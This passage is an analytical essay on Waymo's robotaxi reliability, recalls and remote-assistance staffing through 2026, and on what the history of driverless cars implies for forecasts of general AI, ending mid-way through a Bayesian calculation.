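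The required mileage can also approach or exceed what all Americans drive in a year, about 3.2 trillion miles. At a = 2, two more nines would take Waymo's total to about 2.7 trillion miles. At a = 1.25, one more nine would require more than eight years of the entire country's driving. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses an engineering model in which failures also fall as a power of mileage, and finds that the required driving can easily take decades unless the exponent improves or the cars keep to easier roads.

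Nobody has measured the value of a for driving, and the model leaves out two ways a fleet could do better than it predicts. Engineers can invent rare situations in simulation without waiting to meet them, and a car may handle a new situation because it resembles an old one. The model also assumes that a fleet has mastered a situation once it has met it, which makes its predictions too optimistic.

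Waymo argues that its cars have driven enough miles to cover most rare situations. It equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, so a situation that a person meets once in ten lifetimes would already have come up about 25 times. The company says its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not cope with such situations. This is a good argument about situations that cause crashes, but it hardly applies to dangerous driving that does not end in a crash.

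### Failures that came back after a fix

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026 its cars repeatedly drove past ramp closures and into construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Potter (2026) says in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the recall report described more than a dozen such entries. Waymo updated the software and went back to the freeways at the end of July.

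Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars drove into the same active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Regulators stressed that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

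Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It had no software fix ready, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo's trouble with flooded roads followed a similar pattern. The company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and sent out a software update. Later a car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company had to stop service there, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) recounts. In November, during heavy rain in San Francisco, several cars instead stopped in or near the water and blocked the road, and Waymo paused its service in the city. Stopping is much safer than driving into a flood, so the November trouble may even be a side effect of greater caution, but taxis that block a road in a storm are still not working as they should.

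The clearest case of a fix that did not work involves school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 and recalled about 3,000 cars that December because they had passed buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

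The same report describes a new problem with police hand signals. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall two weeks later.

| Situation | Earlier fix | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Recall in June 2026 and a software update | 11 more entries, California's ban and a second recall |
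| Flooded roads | Recall in May 2026 and a software update | Another car in a flooded street; cars blocking roads in November |
| Stopped school buses | Software update and recall in late 2025 | Most of the violations under investigation |
| Police hand signals | Update finished in November 2026 | Too early to tell |

Only the hand-signal crash looks like a rare case that nobody would have thought to test, and even there the general task is an old one. The others are repeated failures in common situations that Waymo already knew about. Roadworks are common on freeways, and American drivers meet school buses on any school-day morning.

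Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", but it hasn't published how many closures its cars handled correctly, so one can't say how unreliable they were. Eleven failures in 1,100 closures would mean 99% reliability (two nines), while eleven in 110,000 would mean 99.99% (four nines). The failures also aren't independent, since every car runs much the same software, and if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to as well. Waymo issued its first recall in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same truck within minutes of each other, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024).

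The long-tail model can account for these repeats in two ways. First, the cars may have to encounter a situation several times before the engineers get it right. If they need ten encounters, a fleet must drive ten times as far to reach any given level of reliability, but each further nine still multiplies the required mileage by the same factor as before. Second, "construction closure" may be hundreds of different situations, with cones, barriers, signs and workers in different arrangements, and fixing one doesn't fix the rest. The tail is then heavier than it looked, and every future nine takes longer.

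The June recall report gives some support to the second. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. So in some cases a car may have recognised the closure and driven in to avoid another hazard, a mistake of judgement that better recognition would not prevent.

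Hardly any of this shows up in the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Waymo's cars may hurt far fewer people per mile than human drivers on city streets, and California may still have been right to take them off the freeways.

### Common sense or more data

One explanation for the repeats is Melanie Mitchell's view that AI lacks common sense. A person who sees cones and workers understands that the lane is shut because people are standing in it, and can apply that understanding to every arrangement of cones. A system without that understanding would have to learn the arrangements one group at a time, and would keep encountering new ones.

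The opposing view is that larger models trained on more varied data will supply the missing understanding. Patel suggested to Karpathy in 2025 that models trained on huge amounts of text and images already have the perception and basic common sense that driverless cars took so long to acquire. Using AI in a new field would then be like taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that the newer models are more general, but said that nobody knows how much of this ability they already provide and that they still have many gaps.

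The comparison with a new city has held up well so far. Waymo took five years to go from one metropolitan area to five, then opened ten more in 2026. But its freeway trouble came in Phoenix and around San Francisco, where its cars had driven for years. Moving from city streets to freeways in a familiar place has been harder than moving to an unfamiliar city. More experience with one kind of driving evidently helps with similar driving, but it is less clear that it helps with other kinds.

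Patel gave a person waving traffic down the road as an example of something a modern system would not need special training to handle. A year later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet over hand signals. The car involved followed an officer's directions until it lost sight of him, which suggests it may not have kept track of the fact that he was still there. Infants learn very early that a hidden person is still there, and this knowledge is part of what Mitchell means by common sense. Still, Waymo had an update on every car by early November, and if it works, the problem may have been as ordinary as how long the software stores an instruction. Waymo hasn't said how much its cars rely on the kind of model Patel had in mind, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what such models can do.

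The crash record counts much more heavily against the strong version of Mitchell's view. If safe driving on ordinary streets required human common sense, Waymo's cars should have more injury crashes than human drivers, and they have far fewer. Human drivers also end up in closed lanes and flooded underpasses despite their common sense, and nobody has published a rate for them comparable to Waymo's. Common sense seems to let people correct a mistake after one example, without a software update and a second recall. Waymo's return to the freeways, whenever California allows it, will be a fair test of whether its engineers can get the same result from more data.

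## Restricted areas and remote staff: how the goal was changed to be met

When Musk promised a driverless car in 2015, he meant one that could handle any road in any conditions. The driverless cars that now carry passengers don't have to do that. Their task is easier because they keep to areas their makers have studied in advance, and remote staff advise them when the software's confidence is low. Waymo was open about the restricted areas from the start, and an early permit application described driverless cars that stayed inside a defined area where the company had already tested extensively.

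### Making the job easier

Before Waymo opens an area, it drives the streets and builds a detailed map of the lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. The car matches its laser readings against the map to find its position to within centimetres. Since the map already contains the lanes, the software can concentrate on things that move or have changed. But somebody has to keep the map current. The map is least reliable at roadworks, where Waymo's cars have had much of their recent trouble.

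Extra sensors help too. Lasers measure distance directly, so the software doesn't have to estimate it from a picture, and radar works better in rain and fog. The sensor set Waymo announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four laser units and six radars. The previous set had 29 cameras and five laser units, which made the taxi expensive.

Waymo also chose which roads and weather its cars would drive in. By September 2020 it had logged more than 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation (Waymo 2020), yet it still opened its first driverless service in dry suburbs with wide streets. It added dense city centres later, and freeways after that. It paused freeway driving for more than two months in 2026, resumed at the end of July, and stopped again in November, when California barred its cars from freeways. In October 2025 the company still described snow as a challenge, so Denver,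 where it opened in September 2026, will be a serious test this winter. A taxi company can also suspend service in a storm, as Waymo did in San Francisco in November, which avoids most of the problem except for cars already on the road.

Tesla tried to avoid these restrictions by relying on cameras and on software meant to work anywhere. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy called this the more scalable strategy and said that Waymo got its early start by using so many sensors. He may be right, but Tesla's driverless taxis also run only in selected parts of certain cities, so no company has yet removed the driver without restricting the area.

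### Opening a new city

After mapping a city, Waymo tests there with trained drivers at the wheel, then with no driver and its own employees as passengers. It then admits the public, usually from a waiting list. It also needs depots, chargers, mechanics and cleaners before it can run a sizeable service.

The permissions vary by state. California requires one permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers in them (CPUC, *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Waymo has had to ask the CPUC for approval to change the models it uses for paid driverless rides. Airports give permission separately. In January 2026, Waymo listed five California airports where it could operate, of which only San Francisco and San Jose are large (Waymo, 2026).

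In mid-August 2026 the CPUC approved a much bigger service area for Waymo. According to Hubbard, the area Waymo reports on grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. Hubbard calls this a statement of intent more than a measure of growth. Waymo opened in San Diego about two weeks later, so permission was probably the last thing it was waiting for.

Opening a city has become much quicker.

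| Area | First driverless runs | Open to everyone | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 |
| Los Angeles | February 2023 | November 2024 | 21 |
| Austin | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 |
| Dallas | Late 2025 | August 2026 | About 9 |

Waymo also now prepares several cities at once, which is how it opened ten in 2026. Engineering explains only part of the improvement. The pandemic interrupted the work in Phoenix, San Francisco had to wait for a state vote, and Texas has required far less paperwork than California. Most of the new cities are also warm and have wide roads. But these reasons alone don't explain a fall from 35 months to nine, which counts against the idea that Waymo has to solve each city from scratch.

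### What the remote staff do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The collected replies begin with one from the driverless-truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and include letters from Waymo and Tesla. Together with Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), they give a fairly full picture of the procedure. At Waymo it goes like this:

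1. The car comes to something ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of cones, and its software sends a question. Nobody has been watching the car up to then. The software may send a question even when it could carry on without an answer.
2. The system passes the question to a free member of staff who has trained for that kind of request.
3. That person sees live pictures from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see what happened before.
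4. The person answers. Usually this means saying which lane the cones close, or whether the car is empty and clean. In harder cases the person can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path round an obstacle.
5. The software checks the answer against what the sensors show at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The member of staff goes back into the pool and takes the next question from any car.

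The exchange takes seconds on average, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software has resolved the situation before anyone answers. If advice doesn't help, a roadside crew drives the car away.

A separate American team deals with crashes and the police. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to move a Waymo himself. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), he took about 30 seconds to get in. While in contact with Waymo, he then took nearly another minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car to a garage.

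Steering a car remotely would be a different job from advising it, mainly because of the delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its staff in the Philippines. A remote driver in the Philippines would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to arrive. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 22 feet in that half second, not counting the driver's reaction time. Advice can still be used after the delay because the car checks it on arrival. Waymo describes one case in which a car held off from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

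Tesla said in its letter to Markey that its staff may take direct control of a car remotely as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles per hour and never going above 10. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training. The other five companies said their staff cannot drive the vehicles.

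### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's figures give part of the answer. From July to September 2026, Hubbard reports, Waymo's cars in the state made 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped, over 4.08 million rides and 33.3 million miles:

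$$\frac{161{,}824}{4.08 \text{ million}} \approx 4 \text{ per 100 rides} \qquad \frac{33.3 \text{ million}}{161{,}824} \approx 206 \text{ miles per stop}$$

An American who drives 13,500 miles a year and needed help this often would be phoning someone more than once a week.

The figure per ride overstates how often passengers experience a stop, because nearly half the miles had no rider aboard. The average ride with a passenger was 4.25 miles long. If stops are equally likely on every mile, about one of these rides in 48 includes a stop.

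On the other hand, the count probably leaves out most requests. It likely includes only what the CPUC calls stoppage events, in which a car stops for two minutes or more and can't proceed without outside help. A question that someone answers in ten seconds wouldn't be counted. Waymo has objected that the measure can also be too broad, because nobody can be certain that a car needed the help unless they review each stop.

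Waymo's staffing gives a rough check on the California rate of one stop every 206 miles. In February the company had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, and its cars drove about four million miles a week. At the California rate, that mileage would produce around 19,400 stops a week. Seventy people on duty round the clock would have 36 minutes for each stop, so they must spend much of their time on other work or waiting. If they spent half their time on requests that took a minute each, they would handle about 350,000 a week, or one every 11 miles. This is only an illustration, but it shows that requests could be far more frequent than one every 206 miles.

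It would also be much closer to Cruise's rate. In November 2023, after California had suspended Cruise's permits, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time. The company said this meant one session every four or five miles, and that it had one staff member for every 15 to 20 cars. If the two companies' figures are taken at face value, Waymo's cars need help 40 to 50 times less often. But Cruise counted every session, including those its cars resolved by themselves, so the figures don't show how much better Waymo is.

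The staffing ratios are easier to compare. Waymo had one person on duty for about 43 cars. Each car averaged about 1,300 miles a week. At 15 miles per hour, that means it was on the road about half the time. So there was one person for every 20-odd cars on the road, only slightly better than the ratio Cruise claimed in 2023.

Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and would keep falling. In California, the rate of assisted stops was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters are too few to refute the company, particularly since requests and stops differ, but outsiders can't yet see the improvement.

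### Whether the person has gone or only moved

Karpathy told Patel that the companies have only moved the human driver out of the passengers' sight. The operators answer that the car does all the driving and that staff only advise. Karpathy admitted that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system, but suggested that staff might sometimes take part in the driving. Waymo denies this, and an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, spent several days at one of its centres in 2025 and confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of assistance. Although Waymo arranged the audit, it is better evidence than Karpathy's guess.

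The number of remote workers per car is one way to judge how much people are still needed. With one remote worker for every 20-odd cars on the road, more than nine in ten drivers are gone. If each car needed its own remote worker, Karpathy would be right.

Cars that rely on remote staff can be left waiting when the staff can't answer. The companies say that their vehicles will pull over or come to a safe stop if the connection fails. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m., requests came faster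 than staff could answer. Cars waiting at junctions added to the jams, and Waymo suspended the service within an hour.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to Waymo. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the cars after the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand. Some of the stops were due to bad traffic, not dark signals.

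So the cars could avoid crashing without staff but needed them to keep moving. Waymo responded partly by relying on staff less. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which cuts the number of questions its cars send to staff. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) describes a further lesson, that a car should sometimes go ahead without waiting for a reply. This seems sensible at a dark junction, although it also removes a human check. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, wants regulators to set rules for how operators use remote staff.

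Bad advice from remote staff is a problem even when the connection works. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The companies all say that their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that remote staff can affect safety, so saying they "only advise" somewhat understates their role.

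The most useful number would be the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. Markey asked for it, but no company gave it. Motional, a robotaxi company, came closest to describing progress when it said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Without the totals, the drop could mean that the cars now handle obstacles well or that remote staff now get more requests about everything else.

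### Is driving solved in December 2026?

Self-driving is solved within Waymo's areas if "solved" means that a member of the public can order a car with nobody at the wheel and get across town more safely than with an average human driver. Waymo has done this for years in Phoenix and San Francisco, with a good injury record. This is true of city streets on most days. Waymo stopped using freeways again in November and has not resumed, and it may suspend service in a flood.

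Self-driving remains unsolved if the car must be able to use any road that a licensed driver can. A newly licensed driver in California may use any road in the state, but a driverless Waymo must stay inside its approved area and, since the state's ban in November, off the freeways there. No company claims to have a car that can go everywhere, and the move from city streets to freeways has gone badly enough that this version of the goal still looks distant.

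Karpathy's standard is that people no longer need to get a driving licence. Some people who live and work inside a served area can manage without one, but many of them could already do so with ordinary taxis. Most Americans still need one, since Waymo serves 15 cities and gives about one ride for every 500 that Uber does. Brooks comes close to requiring that the car never need human help. That standard hasn't been met either, since remote staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines answer questions all day.

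No one has shown that driverless taxis are profitable, and the heavy losses at the Alphabet division that includes Waymo are not encouraging. In California, almost half of Waymo's miles earned nothing in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard notes that empty miles still use remote staff, because assisted stops rise with miles driven rather than rides given. Karpathy expects making the service economical to be a slog. Waymo could already be making money in San Francisco while losing it in the ten cities it has just opened, but Alphabet doesn't publish results by city.

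## The argument from driverless cars to general AI

People draw two arguments about AGI from the history of driverless cars, and often conflate them. The first is that an AGI would have to be able to drive, so AGI can't arrive before driving is solved. The second is that driverless cars are a precedent, and whatever made them late will make AGI late too. If someone built a car tomorrow that could drive anywhere, the first argument would no longer limit how soon AGI could arrive, but the second would still stand, because the car would have been late.

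### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, made the lower-bound argument in 2019. A car can drive itself without human-level intelligence, he wrote, but anything with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive. In steps, the argument is:

1. An AI with human-level general intelligence could drive as well as a person.
2. Cars that drive themselves as well as a person are decades away.
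3. So human-level general AI is at least as many decades away.

Brooks's evidence for premise 2 was Chris Urmson's remark that driverless cars would come into use over the next 30 to 50 years, which gives a range of 2049 to 2069. Several readers objected that cities could bring driverless cars into use sooner by rebuilding their roads. Brooks agreed that they probably would, but said his argument concerned only Level 5 driving on existing roads. If general AI includes every ability needed for Level 5 driving and more, and Level 5 driving takes 30 to 50 years, then general AI will take at least as long.

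If both premises are true, the argument rules out some well-known forecasts of human-level AI. In a survey at a 2018 conference on the subject, 37% of respondents expected it within five to ten years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2029. Brooks also called a group of 18 experts wildly optimistic on average, but their average date was 2099, thirty years after the end of Urmson's range, so the argument alone does not contradict them. For that, Brooks needs his further belief that driving is a very low bound and that a great deal of work will remain after it. He was one of the 18 and answered 2200, though he later wished he had said 2300.

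### What driverless taxis do to the lower bound

In the same essay Brooks gave three tests for a real driverless taxi. It must have no safety driver, the public must be able to choose the destination and pay, and it must use ordinary streets alongside human drivers. Waymo passed all three in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, about a year and a half after the essay.

He also wanted people to be able to go anywhere an ordinary taxi would take them, and Waymo still fails this test. It doesn't serve Los Angeles's main airport, and in November 2026 it stopped freeway rides without saying for how long (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

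Whether premise 2 is true therefore depends on what "driving" means. If it means a taxi service in chosen areas, the premise was false, and the argument shows only that AGI could not have arrived before 2020. If it means Level 5, the premise could still be true. No company has a Level 5 car, although Musk has been promising one within a year or two since 2015, and 2049 is more than twenty years away.

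Even the Level 5 version of the argument compares the date when driverless cars become common, which Urmson put 30 to 50 years away, with the date when AGI first exists. AGI might also spread slowly after somebody built it. One reader quoted Urmson's forecasts of tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within about five years. Brooks replied that these would not be Level 5 and that there would not be that many by 2021 anyway. He was right about the numbers, since Waymo's fleet did not reach about 4,000 until 2026, but his reply did not fix the comparison.

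There is a deeper difficulty, which would remain even if Urmson had been talking about Level 5. Write T(cars) for the date when work on driverless cars would succeed by itself, and T(AGI) for the date when somebody builds an AGI. If an AGI can drive, then driving is solved at whichever date comes first:

$$T(\text{driving}) = \min\big(T(\text{cars}),\ T(\text{AGI})\big)$$

It follows that driving can't be solved later than AGI. But an engineer who predicts progress in car software is estimating T(cars), which the formula allows to be earlier or later than T(AGI). Suppose T(cars) is 2060, and a laboratory that has never worked on cars builds an AGI in 2035. Driving is then solved in 2035, even if the engineer correctly predicted that car software alone would take until 2060. To defend premise 2, Brooks has to assume that nobody will build an AGI before 2049, which is what he set out to show.

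He could answer that driving is so much easier than general intelligence that machines would learn to drive early on any route to AGI. That may be so, but it is a claim about the order in which machines acquire abilities, and Moravec's paradox is a good reason to doubt it.

Premise 1 is also not obviously true. Brooks was thinking of an AI that can do whatever people can. But if AGI means AI able to do most intellectual work, a system could qualify without being able to drive. A large model in a data centre might take two seconds to respond, and at 30 miles per hour a car covers 88 feet in that time. Such an AI could presumably help design a smaller, faster program for the car, but people would still have to build and test it, so driverless cars could arrive after AGI.

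The lower bound can be used to check whether human-level AI exists now. Nobody has a car that can drive wherever a person can, so nobody has human-level AI in the sense Brooks had in mind. The argument is of little help in predicting how long that will remain true.

### Driving as a precedent

The argument from precedent doesn't require an AGI to drive. It needs only a similarity between the two projects:

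1. Driverless cars arrived much later than people expected when they saw the early demonstrations.
2. They were late because they had to be extremely reliable, had to cope with many rare situations, and then had to win acceptance and cover their costs.
3. Most of the other work that an AGI would do has these features.
4. Today's AI is at the stage driving had reached when its demonstrations began to impress people.
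5. So AGI is further away than it looks.

Different people have supplied different parts of this argument. Andrej Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that many of his intuitions about AI come from his five years at Tesla, and that those years lengthened his forecasts. He expects agents that could do the work of an employee or an intern to take about a decade. That figure is an impression rather than a calculation. He said he has watched people make predictions about AI for around 15 years, and when he averages it all out, "it just feels like a decade".

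Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, compared the mood of the AI industry with that of the self-driving industry in 2018 (premise 4). He had been too optimistic about self-driving himself. He started covering driverless cars more closely in 2017 because he thought they were about to become a large business, and he was excited the next year when Waymo agreed to take up to 62,000 minivans.

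Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add slow, expensive feedback to the list of causes. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second, and a simple rule determined who had won each one. A company teaching a car to drive has to send out a fleet and pay people to find the mistakes. Simulation helps, but its accuracy is limited by how well its makers understand real streets. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that many important jobs have both a long tail of unusual situations and slow, expensive feedback. They call the slow progress in driving and other fields a "bearish signal" for AGI by 2043.

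Their headline estimate, a 0.4% chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost by 2043, depends surprisingly little on driving. It is the product of ten probabilities. Driving bears mainly on two of them, a 60% chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms in time and a 40% chance that they find a way to train AI on human jobs faster than people learn them. A reader who thought both steps were certain would multiply the other eight and get

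$$\frac{0.4\%}{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 1.7\%$$

Most of their pessimism comes from other steps, especially the cost of running an AGI.

### Whether the reasons for the delay carry over

Almost everyone agrees that public forecasts predicted driverless cars too soon, though specialists were more cautious than executives. Karpathy objected even to Patel's question of why self-driving had taken a decade, because he thinks it still isn't finished.

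It is harder to know how much each cause contributed to the delay. Patel pointed to the limited size of driving models, a constraint that AI for office work mostly avoids. A car's computer has to react in a fraction of a second and run off the car's battery. Tesla set a limit of about 100 watts for its driving chip, while a single chip in an AI data centre can draw ten times that. Patel guessed that a driving model has only tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, whereas the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. If small models contributed to the delay in driving, that part of the delay won't recur with office work.

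Karpathy thought this was roughly right. He added that AI would also be limited in how fast it could take on office work on a huge scale, because companies would need an enormous amount of computing to serve everyone. But companies can buy extra computing more easily for a data centre than for a car.

The more possible causes people find for the delay, the weaker the evidence it provides for any one of them. If small onboard computers explain most of it, the delay is poor evidence that today's algorithms lack something fundamental. If slow feedback is the main cause, tasks with fast feedback, such as writing a program that either passes or fails its tests, may not be delayed at all. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the record of driving as evidence for both a missing algorithm and a slow training loop. Both could be real, but the same delay can't count in full as evidence for each.

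### Vigilance and checking

Paul Christiano, who lost about a dozen bets on when driverless taxis would arrive, thinks people have learned too much from this example. He wrote in 2023 that, even among human jobs, driving is known for depending on constant vigilance. Most minutes are easy, but a driver must not get the rare dangerous moment wrong. Drivers also make a long series of quick judgements with no chance to check them, whereas software engineers write tests and can think for as long as they need. Exceptional moments in software engineering more often matter because somebody took an opportunity than because somebody avoided a disaster.

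This is an objection to premise 3, and a small calculation shows its force. Suppose an AI gets 99% of its programming tasks right, and testing catches 99% of its mistakes. Then the share of tasks in which a mistake gets through is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. The tests have taken the system from two nines of reliability to four without any improvement in the AI. A car has to act within a second or so, and nobody can run a junction again to see whether a different choice would have been better.

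Karpathy answers that serious software has more in common with driving than people think. A mistake in such software can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he told Patel that the possible harm is "almost unbounded", whereas a car crash hurts a limited number of people. He makes an exception for casual programming in which people accept whatever the AI writes.

Patel had heard the opposite argument, that a coding agent would be much harder to release if, like a human driver, it could make only one mistake every seven years. But he noticed that an agent writes code constantly, so it would make that mistake in much less calendar time. A company running 10,000 copies round the clock, each at a person's pace, would see one such mistake about every six hours.

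Karpathy is right about the harm, but Christiano's point was about whether anyone can catch a mistake in time. That is much easier with software than with cars, because a company can try a new version on a few customers and withdraw it if it fails. The advantage shrinks when the same AI writes both the code and the tests, because if it misunderstands what the customer wanted, both will contain the same mistake. The tests in the calculation above would then catch far fewer than 99% of the mistakes.

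Karpathy also said that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, and that software in general is far broader. If every kind of work has its own long tail of rare cases, an AGI must handle thousands of tails. This is the better of his two replies, but it depends on whether an AI has to learn each tail separately.

It may not have to if Patel is right that general models have enough common sense to make moving to a new job like moving a driverless car to a new city. Karpathy was unsure of this, but he conceded that a special-purpose system may in some ways be harder to build, because it doesn't come as a by-product of something more general.

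### Whether driving is the easy part

Many people who cite driverless cars as a precedent assume that driving is easier than most of what an AGI would do, and conclude that the rest must take even longer than driving has. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call driving "child's play" compared with AGI. They point out that baby animals and insects can cross unfamiliar ground without bumping into things, and that people have trained apes, rats and goldfish to drive in a rudimentary way.

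Christiano thinks nobody knows whether driving is easier for a machine than engineering or science. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could be just as hard to automate, or harder. He adds that this idea, called Moravec's paradox, was well known long before 2016, so it was not invented to excuse the cars' delay.

The evidence from animals supports Christiano's view at least as well as it supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. If a rat can do something, the ability has probably evolved over a very long time, which by Moravec's reasoning suggests that engineers will find it hard to reproduce. The comparison with driving is also imperfect, because no rat has driven in traffic. Computers beat the best human chess players 23 years before anyone could order a driverless taxi, so a task that is easy for animals can come later than one that is hard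 for people. But this doesn't show that science is easier than driving. Feedback in science is also slow, since an experiment may take months to show that an idea was wrong.

### Copies, permits and airport trains

Part of the delay in self-driving cars came from slow adoption. Waymo has to buy, charge, clean and insure every car it adds. It had more than 4,000 cars in September 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* links to a report that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, which is as many as the Jaguars it was planning for in 2018. A software company can start another copy of a model in minutes and pays only for the computing it uses. When Patel raised this difference, Karpathy agreed entirely and said that anything made of bits is a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world.

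Karpathy thinks that society will slow AI down anyway. He asked what the legal and insurance arrangements would be, and what the equivalent of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be in other industries. New examples keep appearing with driverless taxis. The Los Angeles Times reports that some San Diego officials want more say over where the taxis go, and that the cars have been taking up public charging stations. Los Angeles's airport authority said it would bring in Waymo once a new passenger train was running, a condition that better driving software would not help meet. The train has been late since 2023 and will open in February 2027 at the earliest.

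How much this matters for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. A hospital that waits five years for its insurer's approval delays the economic effects of AI, and therefore any milestone based on those effects, but not the date when an AI could have done the work.

### Which year of driving is it now?

Premise 4 requires matching today's AI to a moment in the history of self-driving cars, and the choice of moment greatly affects the forecast. In January 2025, Lee compared AI to self-driving cars in 2018. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public 29 months after the minivan deal of May 2018 and took almost eight years from that deal to reach ten metropolitan areas. If AI followed the same schedule from January 2025, systems that do a narrow range of work on their own would arrive around mid-2027, and broader ones in late 2032.

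Karpathy's perfect ride was in about 2014, six years before the public taxi service opened in Phoenix and twelve before the service reached its tenth area. The same intervals, counted from his October 2025 interview, end in about 2031 and 2037. His own guess of a decade falls between them. These dates are weak forecasts, because nobody knows which achievement in AI corresponds to a taxi service in Phoenix. But they show that even people who accept the precedent could disagree by five years or more.

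AI is also probably past the demonstration stage. Karpathy told Patel that he uses coding agents every day and finds them extremely impressive. Coding agents that people use daily are already products, though somebody has to supervise them. A better comparison may be Tesla's supervised driving software, which customers were buying years before any Tesla drove without a person watching. If so, AI could earn a great deal of money and still be a long way from working unsupervised.

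Christiano also noticed a difference in expert opinion. In 2023 he gave transformative AI, meaning systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert, about a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033. In hindsight, he thought he should have given the taxis in his bets roughly the same chance. People working on driverless cars had thought 30% too high for the taxis, while the AGI researchers he respected most thought it too low for transformative AI. This could mean that AGI is closer than driverless cars were, or that these researchers resemble the car executives more than the cautious specialists. Their agreement is limited evidence because he chose whom to respect.

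### How little one case can show

Even if every premise about driving is right, it is only one case. Suppose there are two possibilities. Either AI goals are late in general, or only physical tasks in which mistakes are dangerous are late. Somebody who thinks these equally likely then learns that driverless cars were late. Say that this was 90% likely if AI goals are late in general, and 80% likely if only dangerous physical tasks are. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AI goals are late in general becomes

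$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.85} \approx 53\%$$

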